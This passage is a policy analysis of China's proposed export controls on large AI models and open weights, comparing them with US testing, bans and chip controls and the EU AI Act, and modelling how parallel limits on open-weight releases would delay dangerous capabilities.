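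A model that meets any one of these criteria needs a licence, according to ChinaTalk (2026). No Chinese model was known to have met the first by 20 October, since the largest training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit. Four met the second: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. The third is vague because the draft names no ranking body and allows rankings by overall performance, specialised skills, number of requests, safety, training efficiency or other measures. A model might therefore need a licence because it ranked among the ten safest. DeepSeek's models have fewer than 2 trillion parameters but might meet the third criterion because so many people use them.

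None of the tests measures danger directly. A laboratory could avoid the size test by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters, and a model that fell to eleventh place would no longer meet the ranking test, even though its abilities had not changed. The tests also don't cover biology. The draft bans exports of techniques for making pathogens more dangerous, but Akin's list of AI entries doesn't mention a model's ability to help someone use those techniques.

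A separate entry restricts models trained on "important data", which Chinese regulators define broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Accounts conflict on how this entry fits with the three tests. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says the restriction covers models that were trained on important data and also have 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. On that reading, Moonshot could export K3 freely as long as it had used no important data. The law firms Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat the entries as separate, so K3 would be restricted for its size alone, and a much smaller model would be restricted if it was trained on important data. The law firms are probably right, because a state-media account also says that important data triggers the restriction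 whatever the model's size.

Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two exceptions to this entry. The first covers data lawfully available to the public. The second applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of what the developer used, the model doesn't materially advance core research in the field concerned, the developer takes security measures, and the model's outputs don't reproduce the data. For a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be 20 billion. Neither exception applies to a model that meets one of the three tests.

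### An easier path for open releases

In answers to reporters, which IT之家 printed in full, the ministry explained which ways of offering a restricted model to foreign users would count as exports under the proposal.

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment |
|---|---|
| API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Copy on the developer's own servers abroad | Export, eligible for an automatic licence |
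| Copy on a foreign customer's servers | Export, needs a licence |
| New open-source release | Export, eligible for an automatic licence |
| Technology already public | Outside the controls |

The ministry says that automatic licensing would let exports go ahead more or less as soon as a company reports them. As a safety measure, this is partly backwards, because Moonshot would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model at one foreign bank, where it would know the customer, but could get an automatic licence to release the same weights to everyone.

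The exclusion for public technology is realistic, since licensing something anyone can download would achieve nothing. But Akin reads the exclusion as covering every AI entry, including the banned ones. On that reading, a program that writes malicious code would escape the ban once someone publishes it. ChinaTalk points out that companies have an incentive to hurry to release large models before the rules become final.

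The proposed controls on large models have another gap because they leave out APIs. CrowdStrike, a security company, said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. If the hackers used the model through DeepSeek's own service, the controls wouldn't have applied.

The proposal therefore does nothing about weights that are already public, and little at present about most new open releases. It would, however, require developers to go through an official before publishing weights. Beijing could later refuse automatic licences for models that are good at hacking or biology, which would reduce catastrophic risk because the control would apply before publication.

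### What is already in force

While the catalogue is under revision, companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies. This includes exports they had started but not finished by 16 October. They must register if they sell technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control, or if the ministry tells them to. On the form, they must state who will receive the technology, where, for what purpose and at what price.

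Those questions don't suit an open release, which has no single recipient and usually no price. But the form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with interim registration, and believes Beijing is collecting information before it decides what to license. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registration isn't itself a licence.

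On 22 October an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), neither company immediately replied to questions and the claim remains unverified. If the claim is accurate, it suggests that officials already treat open release as requiring their permission. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) notes that people abroad were using DeepSeek long before the announcement, so the approval concerns transfers of the technology, not access to the service.

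The ministries took comments until 15 November and apparently hadn't adopted the new catalogue by early December. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* still called it a proposal on 17 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) also called it a proposal. A legal directory listed that article on 3 December, but its text seems to date from the comment period. Registration is the only part in force, and the thresholds could still change.

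### Why Beijing wants the controls

The ministry's first reason is safety. It says that terrorists or other malicious groups could attack infrastructure, defence and government systems with malicious code written by AI, and that controls will help to keep AI under human control. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* repeats this for foreign readers, along with the promise to keep supporting open source.

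Developers have acted as though the danger were real. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent removed some hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Yao Shunyu, now Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' skill at hacking, and soon at biology, would become great enough to do real harm. Not all of this caution is a response to the October proposal, since Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about their vulnerabilities before publishing GLM-5.3 in August.

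A second reading is that Beijing wants leverage. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue as a list of technologies the rest of the world depends on, recently including rare earths and battery materials. World Journal's *反制美封鎖晶片 中收緊AI大模型出口 關鍵技術納管* presents the AI entries as retaliation for American chip controls. In 2020, China similarly restricted exports of algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its American business was sold. But published weights give Beijing very little leverage, because customers can keep what they have. It could threaten only to withhold the next model, or private technology that the weights don't reveal.

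The third reading is that Beijing wants to keep valuable technology at home. This best explains the entry on leading models, which covers intermediate versions of a model and methods for training it efficiently. These are more useful to a competing laboratory than to a terrorist. Other entries cover chip design and the software that links more than 10,000 AI chips. The registration rule on foreign control would also have applied to Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed to be bought by Meta. A Chinese security review later led to the deal's reversal.

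The motives can overlap. ChinaTalk quotes Xi as saying in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security. Safety is the most convincing motive for the ban on malicious code, but it can't explain why the draft also restricts voice recognition and translation of minority languages. A licensing system also gives Beijing leverage, whatever it intended.

Beijing also has reasons to keep open releases easy. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* cites protection against American limits on computing power, wider use of Chinese chips, and the spread of Chinese technical standards to developing countries. Jamestown expects that Beijing may introduce "tiered governance", with different rules for different levels of risk. That would let Beijing keep promoting most open models while holding back a few.

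### American testing and bans

The American government has done much less about publication itself. In August 2026 the White House told companies that its voluntary testing programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models. This excludes many of the strongest models that anyone can download and alter, although a voluntary programme couldn't have made Moonshot hand over a model early.

The US government can still test some open-weight models before their weights are public. Moonshot sold access to K3 for 11 days before it published the weights, and NIST released its assessment on the seventh day. But nothing obliged Moonshot to read the results or to wait if they were bad. It would be worth asking developers to wait longer between launching a model and publishing its weights, because they could do so without giving up open release.

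Officials have also considered bans. The Decoder reported that the administration preferred selective bans to a blanket one. One tool is the Commerce Department's Entity List. American firms need a licence to export controlled goods, software or technology to companies on the list, but the list doesn't stop Americans from downloading what those companies publish. The department added Zhipu, now Z.ai, in January 2025. The company has since published GLM-4.5, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and The Straits Times reports that it offers its products through Amazon's cloud. Listing a developer can make it harder for the company to get chips, which may delay its next model, but it doesn't affect models already released.

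The department can go further and ban foreign technology from the American market, as it did with Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024. That ban was hard to ignore because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates from its maker, whereas a downloaded model keeps working. A ban would also have to cover American products built on Chinese models, such as Cursor's Composer 2, and officials might not know which products those are.

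Limits on government purchases, such as the planned exclusion of DeepSeek from civilian agencies or the wider ban the House committees want, are easier to enforce. They apply when an agency chooses its software. They could prevent a disaster if the agency runs critical systems, but they don't affect what an attacker uses.

### Where export controls can still work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. He begins with two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export them to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for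 all customers.

That directive treated access to a hosted model as an export, which China's proposal expressly does not do. The measure was blunt but worked immediately because all the copies ran on servers Anthropic could control. If the Commerce Department sent Moonshot the same letter about K3, nobody would lose access to the weights.

If Khawam is right, governments should look for things that someone still controls. Before a model's weights are published, these include the training chips, the developer's private weights, and the closed models that a follower might distil. There are fewer after publication, but hosting companies could check who rents the clusters that the largest open models need and watch for signs of an attack. This would hinder criminals who lack their own hardware, but not those who can make do with a smaller model. Governments can also screen orders for synthetic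 DNA, which works regardless of which model the buyer consulted.

Washington has relied on chip controls more than any other kind. It tightened them again in autumn 2026 with measures including a rule on 16 November, and also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries. These controls act months or years before a model exists. They can lengthen the lag, but they slow harmless models as much as dangerous ones and don't affect models that have already been published.

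They also become weaker as Chinese chips improve. unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026) reports that state-owned China Telecom pre-trained an open-weight model, Xing4.1-Preview, on 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910C chips. The model has 285 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token. Its developer says it is meant for programming and long agentic tasks, but this doesn't show that it is good at either.

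By a rough calculation, such a cluster could perform about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, assuming each chip can perform 800 trillion and training uses 35% of that capacity. It would take about 100 days to match the largest known Chinese training runs, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and nearly 17 months to reach 10²⁶. Chip controls can therefore hold back a Chinese laboratory that wants to match the biggest American training runs, but they can't stop China from producing more open models of roughly the present size, which will become stronger as methods improve.

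### When an open model loses its European exemption

The European Union's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Developers of open models are exempt from writing technical documentation for regulators and from giving information to companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and describe the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone use, change and share the model. Exempt developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

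A model loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, though a developer can contest the presumption and the European Commission can designate a smaller model. This threshold is a tenth of China's proposed one. The largest Chinese models, at about 2 × 10²⁵, exceed the EU threshold, but Kimi K2.5, at an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴, does not.

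A model can also lose the exemption if its licence is too restrictive. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence doesn't count as free and open if it limits use by companies with more than a set number of users, or requires a separate commercial agreement for some uses. The newer Chinese licences that require large users to negotiate may therefore not qualify.

A developer whose model poses systemic risk must notify the Commission, run tests that include attacks on the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. These duties apply to open and closed models alike, and they can help if they change what the developer publishes. But the Act doesn't require approval before release. The Commission can later demand that a developer withdraw or recall a model, but for open weights this would do little more than remove the official download. A Chinese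 company with no business in Europe might also ignore a fine.

The Act places few duties on people who alter a model. Under the guidelines, they normally take on a provider's duties only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, and someone planning an attack wouldn't comply anyway.

### If only one country restricts releases

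The main objection to any of these limits is that releases will come from other countries instead. A developer could move to a country with looser rules, or a foreign competitor could publish an equally good model.

Governments can do something about a laboratory moving abroad. The laboratory needs chips, staff and the right to take its technology with it, and China showed in the Manus case that it will pursue a company that has already left. A foreign competitor is harder to stop because it is outside the government's reach from the start.

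The risk of misuse depends on when someone first releases an open-weight model with a given dangerous ability. In the invented example below, someone outside the United States and China would release such a model in month 15. Chinese and American developers would do so earlier, one in month 6 and the other in month 8, and the table shows the result for either order.

| Rule | Chinese developer ready in month 6, American in month 8 | American developer ready in month 6, Chinese in month 8 |
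|---|---|---|
| No limits | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| US limit on American releases | Month 6 | Month 8 |
| US ban on using Chinese models | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| Chinese limit on Chinese releases | Month 8 | Month 6 |
| Limits in both countries | Month 15 | Month 15 |

The objection holds for the first column, which looks more like the world of 2026. An American limit on open weights delays nothing if a Chinese model is released first. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already keep their best weights private, so the limit would mainly affect companies such as Amazon, whose open models have not yet been shown to compete with the Chinese ones.

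In the second column, the same limit gains two months. If an American company built an open model well ahead of any Chinese one, withholding the weights would matter, and the objection would no longer be a good reason to publish. A sensible American rule would therefore apply only to models with dangerous abilities that no open model yet has. It would have little effect on American developers while they trailed and would start to restrict them when they led.

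A ban on using Chinese models in the United States would not change when their weights become available, so it could help prevent accidents and sabotage but not misuse.

Parallel limits by both governments gain nine months in either case, far more than the limits gain separately. The gain depends on how far behind the rest of the world is. Mistral, in France, also publishes open weights, and developers in other countries can start from models that are already public. But they would need American or Chinese chips to go much further, so the two governments would have some influence over them if they agreed on a limit.

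Leaks would reduce the gain. If six restricted laboratories each had a 5% chance per year of losing their weights to someone who published them, the chance of at least one leak in nine months would be about 21%. The limits would probably still last, but only if both governments required laboratories to protect their weights.

An agreement not to publish model weights would be easier to monitor than one to slow down development. Neither side can easily tell whether the other has resumed training, but everyone can see a new open model and test it. But a violation would do its damage before anyone could respond, and a government could claim that a deliberate release was a leak. Monitoring could still deter violations if each side wanted the agreement to continue.

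### Whether China will always publish

Many arguments against American limits assume that Chinese developers will keep publishing their strongest models. Announcement 48 makes that assumption less safe, because Beijing is claiming the power to decide whether weights leave the country. According to Ding and Anderson, Alibaba has released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights. The company, one of the world's most prolific publishers of open models, may have wanted to sell access, anticipate the rules or keep hacking skills from spreading.

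The draft's size limit will matter more as models grow. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times, and ChinaTalk expects the next models from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai to pass 2 trillion. If they do, most leading Chinese releases would need a licence after one or two more model generations.

But companies that need a licence may still get one. The first two to register reportedly got through within a week, the ministry promises automatic approval for open source, and Beijing still benefits from the spread of Chinese models. For now, China will most likely keep publishing most models and withhold a few, for reasons that may have little to do with catastrophic risk.

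This weakens the claim that American restraint is pointless, though it doesn't show that China would match that restraint. It also means American negotiators could ask Beijing to remove from the automatic path any models that pass an agreed danger level in hacking or biology. Beijing wouldn't have to invent a way of controlling open releases to do this.

Washington would have more trouble keeping its side of such a bargain. American export rules generally don't cover published technology, and even the strict AI Diffusion Rule exempted published weights. A federal appeals court held in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and a developer would surely argue that it protects weights too. Congress would probably have to pass a new law before the government could bar an American company from publishing weights, and the courts might strike down that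 law.
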